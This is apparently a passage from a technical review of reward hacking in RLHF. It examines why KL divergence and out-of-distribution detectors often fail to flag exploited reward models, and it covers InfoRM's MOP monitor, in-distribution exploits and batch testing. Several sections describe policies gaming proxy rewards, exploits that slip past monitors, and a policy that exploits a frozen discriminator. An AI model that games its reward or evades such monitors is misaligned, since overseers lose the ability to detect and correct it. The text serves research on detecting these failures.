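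This is a small study. The coverage results come from a single random seed, and all the hackers exploited the same proxy. They also learned their exploits by copying a scripted player, because seven attempts to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning had failed. The last attempt had no KL penalty, so freedom to move away from the reference policy was not enough to cause reward hacking.

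### Using KL as an alarm

KL from the reference policy doesn't reliably show when the proxy fails. Labelers preferred the 14-nat Reddit policy's summaries to human-written ones, and the best Wordle player had moved far enough to set off the coverage alarm. Failure can also occur at low KL. The heavy-tailed construction needs only 0.02 nats, and one real training run, discussed again under sparse checks, collapsed at 1.35.

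KL is most useful for repeating a run that developers have already checked. Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed training method, gold reward followed a regular curve as KL increased. A developer who has used gold labels to find the peak once can therefore use KL to tell when a similar run is approaching it. A new reward model, a different algorithm or fresh labels can move the peak, and finding it again takes more gold labels.

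## Why deep networks are poor at recognising unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution score estimates how unlike the training data a single output is, whereas KL divergence describes a whole policy. Developers who want such a score for a reward model can draw on about ten years of research on out-of-distribution detection, most of it on images. The detectors do well on many benchmarks but fail on some cases that look very easy. Most of the reasons for these failures apply to text too.

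### The task and its usual measure

A detector normally learns only from familiar examples. It then scores each new input and classifies it as unfamiliar if the score passes a threshold. To test the detector, researchers mix held-out familiar inputs with outliers, which are inputs from a different dataset.

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random outlier as more unfamiliar than a random familiar input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that, more often than not, the detector rates the outlier as the more familiar of the two.

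A detector with a good AUROC can still miss most outliers when false alarms must be rare. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs and outliers are both normally distributed with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.9 then means their averages are 1.8 standard deviations apart, and a threshold that only 1% of familiar inputs exceed catches about 30% of the outliers. Papers often also report the share of outliers that a detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which would be 43% here.

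### House numbers that were likelier than the training photographs

An old and intuitive approach is to train a generative model, which assigns a probability density (its likelihood) to every possible input, and treat low likelihood as a sign of unfamiliarity. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely. They trained the model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of things like dogs and trucks, and then measured the likelihood it assigned to images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

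The model assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to held-out photographs. The house numbers needed 2.39 bits per colour value on average and the photographs 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of $2^{3300}$ in likelihood.

Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and so did models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models changed almost nothing, so all five shared the error. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood. When a model was trained on house numbers instead, it correctly gave the photographs a lower likelihood.

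### Likelihood is not familiarity

The result looks less odd after some arithmetic with a normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, where each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-likelihood of a point $x$ is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1000}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac12 \lVert x \rVert^2$$

In a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, the log density at $x$ is $\lVert x \rVert^2/2$ lower than at the centre. For a typical sample, $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1, or about 1,000, so its log density is about 500 nats lower than the centre's. Yet samples almost never fall near the centre. Their typical distance from it is 31.6, and fewer than one in $10^{20}$ comes within 25.

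Likelihood here is probability per unit of volume, and there is far more volume at a distance of 31.6 from the centre than near it. Zhang and Wischik (2022) use this fact in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* to argue that people wrongly equate low density with a lack of nearby training examples.

The same thing happens with sequences such as text, although they have no volume. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. It is about $e^{162}$ times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but it never turns up in practice because there are so many sequences with about 600 heads. Similarly, a bland, repetitive summary could be more likely under a language model than any particular good one.

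Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a general formula. If outliers come from a distribution $Q$ and the model's distribution is $P_\theta$, their average log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) - H(Q)$$

The KL term lowers the average log-likelihood of outliers whose distribution differs from the model's, which is what a detector needs. But lower entropy, $H(Q)$, raises it, and simple outliers have low entropy because they vary little. Suppose the outliers come from a normal distribution with half the familiar data's standard deviation in each of the 1,000 dimensions. The KL term lowers their average log-likelihood by 318 nats, but their entropy is 693 nats lower than that of the familiar data. Their average log-likelihood is therefore 375 nats higher than the familiar data's, even though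 the model fits the familiar data perfectly.

Images of house numbers seem to be a case of this kind. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the pixel values in these images had roughly the same average as those in the photographs but a smaller variance, and that making images greyer raised their likelihood.

Entropy is probably not the whole explanation. If house numbers could never occur among the training photographs, a perfect model would give house numbers a likelihood of zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore accept that the model's poor fit may be part of the problem.

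Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, show how poor fit can do this. They fit a single normal distribution to data with two narrow peaks, at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best fit is centred on 0, so the model's likelihood is highest at a point ten standard deviations from either peak, where there is essentially no data.

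### Repairs that compare two likelihoods

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found this problem in DNA data in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a model on short sequences from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The model's likelihoods separated new classes from known ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on GC content, the share of a sequence's letters that are G or C, so a sequence from an unknown bacterium could receive a higher likelihood than one from a known bacterium because of its GC content alone.

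They fixed this by training a second, background model on the same DNA with random mutations, which destroy the patterns specific to each class but leave broad statistics such as GC content roughly intact. The new score is the log-likelihood under the original model minus the log-likelihood under the background model, so whatever both models capture cancels out. This raised the AUROC to 0.755 for bacteria, and from 0.095 to about 0.93 for distinguishing house numbers from photographs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy causing the problem also cancels, on average, because it appears in both log-likelihoods.

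In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) replaced the second model with an ordinary image compressor. They had found that the models almost always gave simpler images higher likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was below −0.9. Their score is the number of bits the image needs under the model minus the number it needs under the compressor. An image of a house number needs few bits under both, so its simplicity no longer makes it look familiar.

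The table gives their AUROCs for two models trained on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++ generates an image one pixel at a time.

| Outliers | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
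| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction works very well for house numbers. It helps much less with CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar in style but show different things, and for one model it makes Tiny ImageNet harder to detect. Tests on noise alone would not have revealed any problem with plain likelihood.

Zhang and Wischik explain why the choice of outliers matters so much. The best test for telling two known distributions apart is the ratio of their likelihoods, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. A detector's designer doesn't know the outliers' distribution, so each repair relies on a guess about it. Ren and colleagues in effect guess that outliers look like mutated training data, and Serrà and colleagues that they look like whatever compresses well. Using likelihood alone amounts to guessing that outliers are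 spread evenly over all possible inputs. For a reward model, the designer would have to guess what exploits look like before seeing them.

### Typicality and batch tests

A typicality test also flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high. It therefore catches the centre of the 1,000-dimensional distribution, whose log-likelihood is 22 standard deviations above that of a typical sample. But it misses a point whose first coordinate is 31.6 and whose other 999 coordinates are 0, because that point has a typical likelihood even though no real sample looks like it.

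This can happen with real data too. Song and colleagues found that a model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten Japanese characters almost the same range of likelihoods as the clothing, so no threshold on the likelihood of single images, high or low, can separate the two sets.

Testing inputs in batches was more successful. Some networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale internal activity using its mean and variance, usually taken from the training data. When Song and colleagues recomputed these statistics from the batch under test, the number of bits needed to encode each colour value rose from 2.44 to 11.10 for images of house numbers, but only from 3.48 to 3.51 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

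A monitor that samples several hundred outputs at a time could in principle use something similar. It would probably work less well if only a few outputs were exploits, because they would hardly change the batch's statistics.

### Detectors built on a classifier

The other main family of detectors starts from a network that somebody has already trained to sort inputs into classes. Four methods are common:

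- Softmax confidence is the probability the network gives to its top class. Low confidence counts as unfamiliar.
- Energy scores combine the raw class scores $f_c$ before they become probabilities, as $T\log\sum_c e^{f_c/T}$ with a constant $T$. A low value counts as unfamiliar.
- Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes the class scores. It is the distance to the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features normally vary in each direction.
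- Nearest-neighbour methods use the distance to the closest training examples in the same feature space.

A reward model also has features, so Mahalanobis distance can be applied to it fairly directly. That does not guarantee good results, because the same method can do very well on one problem and fail on another. When Ren and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance, it had an AUROC of 0.942 for telling digits from clothing and 0.525 for telling new bacteria from known ones. They suggest this is because the digits are quite distinct from the clothing, while the new bacteria sit among the known ones on the same family tree.

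*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this whole family of methods has a problem more basic than the choice of formula. A classifier learns whatever separates its own classes, but nothing in its training makes it learn what separates those classes from everything else.

An outlier can therefore have ordinary features, which is a problem for feature-based methods. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

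Even when the features contain the information needed to detect outliers, irrelevant features can obscure it. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required access to the outliers, and the best directions for one set of outliers made detection worse on other sets.

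Confidence-based methods measure whether a network is unsure which of its classes to choose. A network can be unsure about a familiar input, such as an ordinary photograph containing two kinds of object. It can also be confident about an unfamiliar one, as when a network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Across 14 image networks and three sets of outliers, softmax confidence missed an average of 66.5% of outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

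Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, the four confidence-based scores they tried missed about 95% of sentence pairs taken from image captions and 83–88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset. The caption pairs pose the same task as the training data, so the model may well have labelled many of them correctly, and failing to flag those would do no harm.

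### A better density model can detect worse

The critique also applies to generative models. Li and colleagues give an example in one dimension, where familiar data have mean 0, outliers have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The model is a normal distribution whose mean the designer can choose. A mean of 0 fits the familiar data perfectly and gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's mean far below 0 ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.92.

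The perfect model ranks these outliers less well because it treats −2 and 2 as equally unlikely, although only 2 suggests an outlier. A model whose mean is far to the left ranks points from left to right, which is the best possible ranking for these outliers but would be terrible for outliers with a mean of −2.

They found the same effect in image features. Mahalanobis distance amounts to fitting a normal distribution to each class. As they deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the measured variances with a generic setting, detection of new objects steadily improved. A diffusion model, a newer type of image generator than those from 2018, detected photographs of textures very poorly but photographs of plants and animals reasonably well.

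### The repairs that Li and colleagues tested

Adding a feature-based score to a confidence-based one helped with textures, but not consistently with other outliers. Larger networks trained on more data did better, and this was the most dependable improvement. Even so, the largest network's features left a gap: a linear classifier trained on both the familiar and the outlier features still had an AUROC below 0.95. (A more flexible classifier might have separated them somewhat better.)

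Outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain about a chosen set of outliers. It improved detection on most of the test sets but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar kinds of object whose appearance had changed. Reward monitoring could face a similar trade-off. The Reddit reward model agreed with labelers about news summaries nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other, so a detector that flagged every news summary would waste labels.

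Adding an explicit "none of these" class worked only for outliers like those used in training. A network trained to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers, also recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but it was unreliable on hamsters and mice.

Their objection to epistemic uncertainty applies directly to reward-model ensembles. Unlimited familiar data would remove all uncertainty about a model's parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but outliers would still exist. In a small test with three classes and a single trainable layer, outlier detection got worse as the training set grew.

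Large networks are far less constrained than that single layer. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained were almost equally accurate on held-out data but disagreed about high-scoring outputs. The argument still suggests that more labels of the same kind could reduce an ensemble's disagreement without making its members more accurate on unfamiliar outputs.

### What familiar data alone can teach

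In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues ask when any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as it sees more examples, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar data and outliers under consideration.

No algorithm meets this standard if the outliers can be anything at all, because the distributions of familiar inputs and outliers may overlap. When both can produce the same input, the best verdict depends on which is more likely to have produced it, and an algorithm can't learn that from familiar examples.

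Fang and colleagues prove that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is unlearnable for ordinary neural networks if there are infinitely many possible inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They allow any detection rule and let the algorithm determine when it has seen enough examples, with no limit fixed in advance. Detection is still impossible in general, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

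Both papers also have positive results. Nearest-neighbour detection works, given enough examples, if the inputs lie in a bounded region and a minimum distance separates all outliers from all familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the minimum distance is unnecessary if the density of either the familiar data or the outliers does not change too abruptly.

Detection is also learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Text of limited length meets the first condition, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{225}$ different 48-token summaries. The guarantee is of no practical use at that size because it depends on training on nearly every familiar input.

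The minimum distance is the more realistic condition, and many benchmarks roughly satisfy it, but reward exploits may not. For example, adding "What should I do?" to a good summary changes the summary only slightly.

### Outliers that somebody searched for

These impossibility results concern the worst case, and detectors often do well in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this may be because benchmarks have convenient properties and their samples are "average-case". AUROC also averages over outliers that nobody selected for their ability to evade the detector.

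Policy training selects, at least indirectly, for exploits that the detector misses, because developers repair the ones it catches and the policy keeps the rest. A detector that catches 99% of exploits on a benchmark could therefore catch almost none of those that remain in the finished policy.

There is some direct evidence that deliberate search defeats these scores. Song and colleagues report that adversarial images, which an attacker alters to fool a model, can get past both plain likelihood and a test that flags unusually high or low likelihoods. Their batch method still reacted to these images. A harder trial would use images altered to fool the batch method itself, which is closer to what happens when a detector's score becomes part of the reward.

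## Out-of-distribution scores applied to a policy's outputs

Either the prompt or the response given to a reward model can be out of distribution. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tests the two separately and together. It uses an open reward model and the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, with the posts, the summaries or both translated into French, Spanish and German.

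| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC for detecting the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% | n/a |
| Posts | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.63 |
| Summaries | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.77 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often they are right. Unfamiliar summaries did more damage than unfamiliar posts and were easier to detect.

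LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed most of them, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. The model was therefore most overconfident about summaries that were only slightly unfamiliar. (After heavy scrambling, the original preference labels may no longer be right.)

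Their detector was an energy score, $\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward model's scores for the two summaries, used in place of class scores. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, it missed about 71% of the translated posts and about the same share of the translated summaries.

The energy-score detector would probably do even worse on reward exploits, which have high reward scores by definition. If training raises both reward scores from 1 to 5, the energy score rises from 1.7 to 5.7, so the detector rates the new outputs as more familiar. A detector for a policy's outputs needs to use something other than the reward.

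Translation and scrambling don't resemble what a policy does under optimization, but this older model is not the only one that loses accuracy. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that many reward models still struggle when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

### A detector inside a compressed reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unfamiliar outputs using a reward model's internal features. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and response into a latent vector of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the reward from that vector alone. InfoRM is trained to predict labelers' choices, with a penalty on the KL divergence between the vector's distribution and a standard normal distribution. Encoding a detail increases this divergence,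 so the network tends to drop details that don't help it predict preferences.

The monitoring procedure has four steps:

1. Run responses from the starting model and from the current policy through InfoRM to get their latent vectors.
2. Compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the starting model's vectors. For each policy response with vector $s$, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$.
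3. Convert each distance into a p-value, the probability that a response from the starting model would lie at least that far out. If the starting model's vectors are normally distributed, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has entries.
4. Report the share of policy responses with a p-value below 0.01. This share is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP.

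With 128 entries, the squared distance averages 128 for the starting model's own responses, and a response counts as an outlier above about 168. MOP should therefore start near 1%. The actual baseline may differ because Miao and colleagues also apply a mapping that makes hacked responses stand out more, and a filter that keeps only samples within a high-probability region. A developer could measure the baseline on fresh responses from the starting model.

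Miao and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, all open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On all 15 datasets, responses labelled as reward hacking lay much further from the starting model's responses than the policy's normal responses did. When the policy was trained against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4's ratings of these policies fell late in training. The researchers tracked MOP on all 15 datasets for Llama 2 but on only three for the other models.

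They also used MOP to decide when to stop training a Llama 2 policy against an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 judged the stopped policy better than both a policy trained to the end and one trained with a KL penalty. This is direct evidence that an out-of-distribution score can be used to time an intervention, although it covers only one model and two datasets. The detector was separate from the reward, since InfoRM was used only for monitoring. But the two reward models were trained on the same human comparisons, so they may share some errors.

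In other runs, Miao and colleagues subtracted the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. MOP then stayed low, but this is expected when the signal is penalised, so GPT-4's comparisons are more informative. On prompts testing harmlessness, the Llama 2 policy trained with this penalty won 39% of comparisons against a policy trained on InfoRM without the penalty, and lost 16%.

### What the hacking labels left out

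Miao and colleagues had no gold reward, so they asked GPT-4 which responses were hacked. Their instructions listed three faults: severe repetition, refusing a harmless question out of excessive caution, and straying far from the topic. In one example, a policy answered a question about soil for cacti and then explained how to move a succulent outdoors.

These labels are based on the response's content, not the proxy's score. A rambling answer that the proxy scored poorly would count as hacked, but a convincing false answer that it scored highly would not, even though only the second is a reward exploit. The experiments therefore show that conspicuously bad responses lie far from the starting model's responses, but not whether the detector would catch subtler exploits, such as the news summaries that left out numbers. The win rates also rely on GPT-4's judgments, so they could miss the same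 faults. Miao and colleagues plot the separation between hacked and normal responses but don't report detection or false-alarm rates.

An exploit could go undetected in at least two ways. An ordinary reward model may reward a detail that InfoRM has learned to discard, so the latent vector barely changes. Or an exploit may have the same latent vector as a good answer because the reward model doesn't distinguish between them.

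Exact answers provide a better test, and Yu and colleagues used them to evaluate their unfamiliarity penalty. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, using only the policy's typical responses to grade-school maths problems. A large prediction error marks a response as unfamiliar. The table shows the share of correct answers when the method picks one of 512 candidates.

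| Problems | Reward model alone | Unfamiliarity score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

With fewer candidates, the reward model alone had reached 79.3%, 11.5% and 17.3%, so it was clearly overoptimized with 512. The penalty recovered much of the loss. However, on the two harder sets, picking the most typical response without the reward model worked better than combining typicality with reward. Much of the benefit there seems to come from relying less on a poor reward model, whether or not the score can detect that model's particular mistakes.

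Yu and colleagues took the internal features from an ordinary reward model. Miao and colleagues had found that outliers in such features did not reliably indicate hacking, so Yu and colleagues' result may depend on the detector, the task or the kind of failure. The features did matter, since accuracy on grade-school maths at 512 candidates reached at most 74.9% when Yu and colleagues predicted a random network's output instead of the features. They selected from a fixed policy's outputs, so no policy could learn responses that the detector misses.

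Developers can also look for unfamiliar patterns in the policy's internal states. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compares groups of eight overoptimized and eight normal responses and finds clear differences in how similar these states are. Its method passes the states to the reward model, which it keeps updating as the policy changes.

### When distance falls and disagreement rises

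In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a case in which an out-of-distribution score and ensemble disagreement pointed in opposite directions. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They used three values (0.31, 1.00 and 2.38) of $\beta$, the setting that controls how strongly this method keeps the policy near its reference. They then trained each resulting policy further against the average score of three smaller reward models. The gold reward came from exact answers to grade-school maths problems.

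Stronger regularization, which one would expect to make a policy safer, came with more damage from reward hacking. As $\beta$ increased, the paper's measure of cumulative damage rose from 31 to 43 and then 146, and disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09. But the most strongly regularized policy's responses were the closest to the average of the reward models' training data, at a cosine distance of 0.163, compared with 0.175 for the least regularized policy.

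Sahoo and colleagues suggest that strong regularization makes a policy's responses less varied and confines them to a narrow region where the reward models happen to disagree, which further training then exploits. Their measurements give this explanation little support. The variety of the responses, measured by entropy, was nearly the same at all three settings, and the most regularized policy gained a little entropy during the second stage. The proof in their appendix also contradicts the explanation, since it shows entropy rising with $\beta$.

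The damage measure also has problems. It divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and adds up only the positive gaps. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap fell to about −3 million, probably because the first measured accuracy was zero and the formula therefore divided later accuracies by a constant of about $10^{-7}$. Negative gaps count as no damage, which could by itself make this run look the safest.

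Three settings of $\beta$ are also too few to establish a trend. If $\beta$ had no effect, the damage scores would still rise with it one time in six, so the paper's claim of significance at the 5% level can't be right. The second-stage penalty also grew with $\beta$, so any difference is hard to attribute to the first stage.

Distance and disagreement moved in opposite directions, although Sahoo and colleagues measured distance before the second stage and disagreement during it. A response can be close to the average of the training data without resembling any example in it. A developer who relied on this distance would have rated the policy with the most disagreement as the safest.

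### Unfamiliar prompts and larger reward models

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, an NVIDIA report on training models meant for release, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They therefore drew their training prompts from the reward model's comparison data. They also removed maths and competitive programming prompts, because exact checkers could reward those more reliably later. In an early experiment, leaving the maths prompts in lowered the score on a maths competition benchmark by 2%.

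This seems to conflict with LeVine and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar prompts do relatively little harm, but their finding comes from scoring fixed pairs of summaries. During training, an unfamiliar prompt also leads the policy to write unfamiliar responses, and each wrong score affects the next update. Developers choose the prompts, so they can check them for familiarity before training begins, which they can't do for responses.

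Wang and colleagues also found that a reward model with 72 billion parameters handled unfamiliar responses better than smaller ones. Policies trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer responses. With a KL penalty, those runs stayed stable for 350 steps. Bounding the rewards and changing how the loss was averaged extended this to 950 steps. A run of about 800 steps with the 72-billion-parameter model needed none of these measures. The two models scored 92.0 and 95.2 on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, so their scores did little to predict how differently they would behave.

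Unfamiliar responses can get low scores rather than inflated ones. When a policy reached its length limit before finishing its reasoning, the reward model usually gave the unfinished text a low score because its training data contained no such text. These low scores helped by discouraging long-winded reasoning. An out-of-distribution detector could flag many of these responses even though the proxy was doing no harm.

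### How many alarms would be real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary outputs, and exploits make up 0.1% of the policy's outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, it flags 95 of the 100 exploits and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary outputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged outputs, about 2%, are exploits.

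The share improves as an exploit spreads or as false alarms become rarer:

| Exploits among outputs | Exploits caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 29% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 50% |

The third row uses the detection rate that LeVine and colleagues measured for translated text. In the last row, half the alarms are real once exploits reach 5% of outputs, but by then the policy has already learned the exploit.

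An alarm on a single output is a poor reason to pause training. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a check of 500 ordinary outputs would produce about 25 alarms, so training would pause at every check.

### Testing whole batches

A developer can instead count the flags in a batch and check whether there are more than usual. With 500 ordinary outputs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the count averages 25 with a standard deviation of about 4.9. A threshold of 40 flags is about three standard deviations above the average, so a batch with no exploits would rarely reach it. If 5% of outputs were exploits, the batch would average about 48 flags and reach the threshold roughly nine times out of ten.

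Such a test can't find rare exploits. If exploits made up 0.1% of outputs, they would raise the average count from 25 to only 25.45, and the developer would need a batch of about 530,000 outputs for the increase to reach three standard deviations.

A batch test can also flag harmless changes. If the policy adopts a new format that people like, many outputs may become unfamiliar at once.

Batch tests are thus better for deciding when to collect labels, and MOP is already a batch statistic. Scores on single outputs can then help choose which outputs to label. In the first example, 200 random outputs would contain 0.2 exploits on average, while 200 flagged outputs would contain almost four.

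## Reward exploits inside the training distribution

A policy can exploit a proxy without producing anything unfamiliar. If the proxy scores some kind of output too highly, and the reference policy occasionally produced that kind, training can make it more common while each individual output still looks normal.

### An exploit made of ordinary outputs

Suppose a proxy overscores 5% of the reference policy's outputs by one unit and scores the rest correctly, so its average error is 0.05. The overscored outputs look typical in every other way. After training, the policy produces only outputs from that 5%, in their original proportions. The proxy's average error rises to 1, even though the reference policy already produced all of these outputs.

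Each of these outputs has become 20 times as likely, so the KL divergence is $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats. That is slightly less than best-of-64 sampling and far less than the 14 nats of the larger Reddit summarizer. An out-of-distribution score flags no more outputs than before. Ensemble disagreement stays flat if all the members make the same error.

The example meets the density-ratio bound exactly. The highest ratio is 20, and 20 times the original average error of 0.05 is 1. The Cauchy-Schwarz version gives the same value, because $C^2 = 0.05 \times 20^2 = 20$ and the mean squared error on the checked data is 0.05, so $C\,e = \sqrt{20 \times 0.05} = 1$. The error can therefore be as large as the bound allows even when every output is familiar.

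Held-out accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, because only 9.5% of random pairs contain exactly one overscored output, and the extra point changes the proxy's choice in such a pair only if the other output is better by less than a point. The KL penalty would not prevent the problem either. If the outputs are otherwise equally good, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.34, seven times the summarizer's setting, to keep overscored outputs to half of what the ideal policy writes.

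Smaller shifts need even less movement. If a policy changes only how often a feature appears, from a share $p$ of its outputs to a share $q$, then

$$\text{KL} = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Raising a feature's frequency from 8% to 50% of outputs, as happened with list-format answers, can add as little as 0.6 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.05$, that is a penalty of 0.03 points of reward.

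The example doesn't explain why labels failed to correct the error. In a labeled set of 130,000 summaries, 5% is 6,500, which should be enough to correct it. An error can survive because the overscored kind of summary is much rarer than 5%, because the reward model has learned to reward something that usually accompanies quality, or because labelers actually prefer that kind of summary.

### Errors too rare for the labels to expose

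Suppose one summary in 10,000 is of the overscored kind, which makes about 13 of the labelled summaries. If these are as good as the others, labelers should choose them in about 6.5 of 13 comparisons. A reward model that overrates them by one point predicts 9.5 wins. The standard deviation of the count is about 1.8, so the labels can't clearly rule out the error. A policy that wrote only this kind of summary would have a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference policy.

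Even tiny reward errors matter when many outputs are about equally good. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when several actions tie for the best, a very small change in the reward can abruptly switch the optimal policy from one of those actions to another. The best achievable reward barely changes, so a chart of average reward would look normal.

Xu also proves that entropy regularization, which rewards a policy for staying random, removes the jumps but makes the policy less optimal. A KL penalty has a similar smoothing effect, but at $\beta = 0.05$ even a 0.1-point error makes one of two equally good summaries seven times as likely as the other.

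### Features that accompany quality

Length, a confident tone and tidy formatting often accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues describe amplifying these surface features as the most common form of reward hacking, and argue that training favours them because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied the problem in simulated robots, where they could calculate the true reward. A script compared recorded runs by their true reward, which gave 52,326 correct comparisons for training each reward model. The researchers then trained some policies on the learned rewards and others on the true rewards.

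| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so the fault lay in the rewards, not the policy optimization. In the recorded runs, faster arm movement correlated with slightly higher reward, and the reaching robot learned to spin its arm. In the feeding task, nearly every run approached the patient from the front, so the reward model learned to give higher reward for moving the spoon further in that direction, and the robot carried it past the mouth and behind the head.

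Test accuracy predicted these failures poorly. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. In the feeding task, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the recorded runs than one learned from clean labels, but further from it on the behaviour that training produced.

These flaws began inside the training data, but the exploits then moved outside it, since no recorded robot had spun so fast. Performance got worse when Tien and colleagues added a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, which might have been expected to help. They trained a discriminator, a network that distinguishes recorded behaviour from a policy's behaviour, and subtracted its estimate of the KL divergence from the reward, trying four penalty strengths. They think the policy also learned to exploit the discriminator, which stayed frozen throughout.

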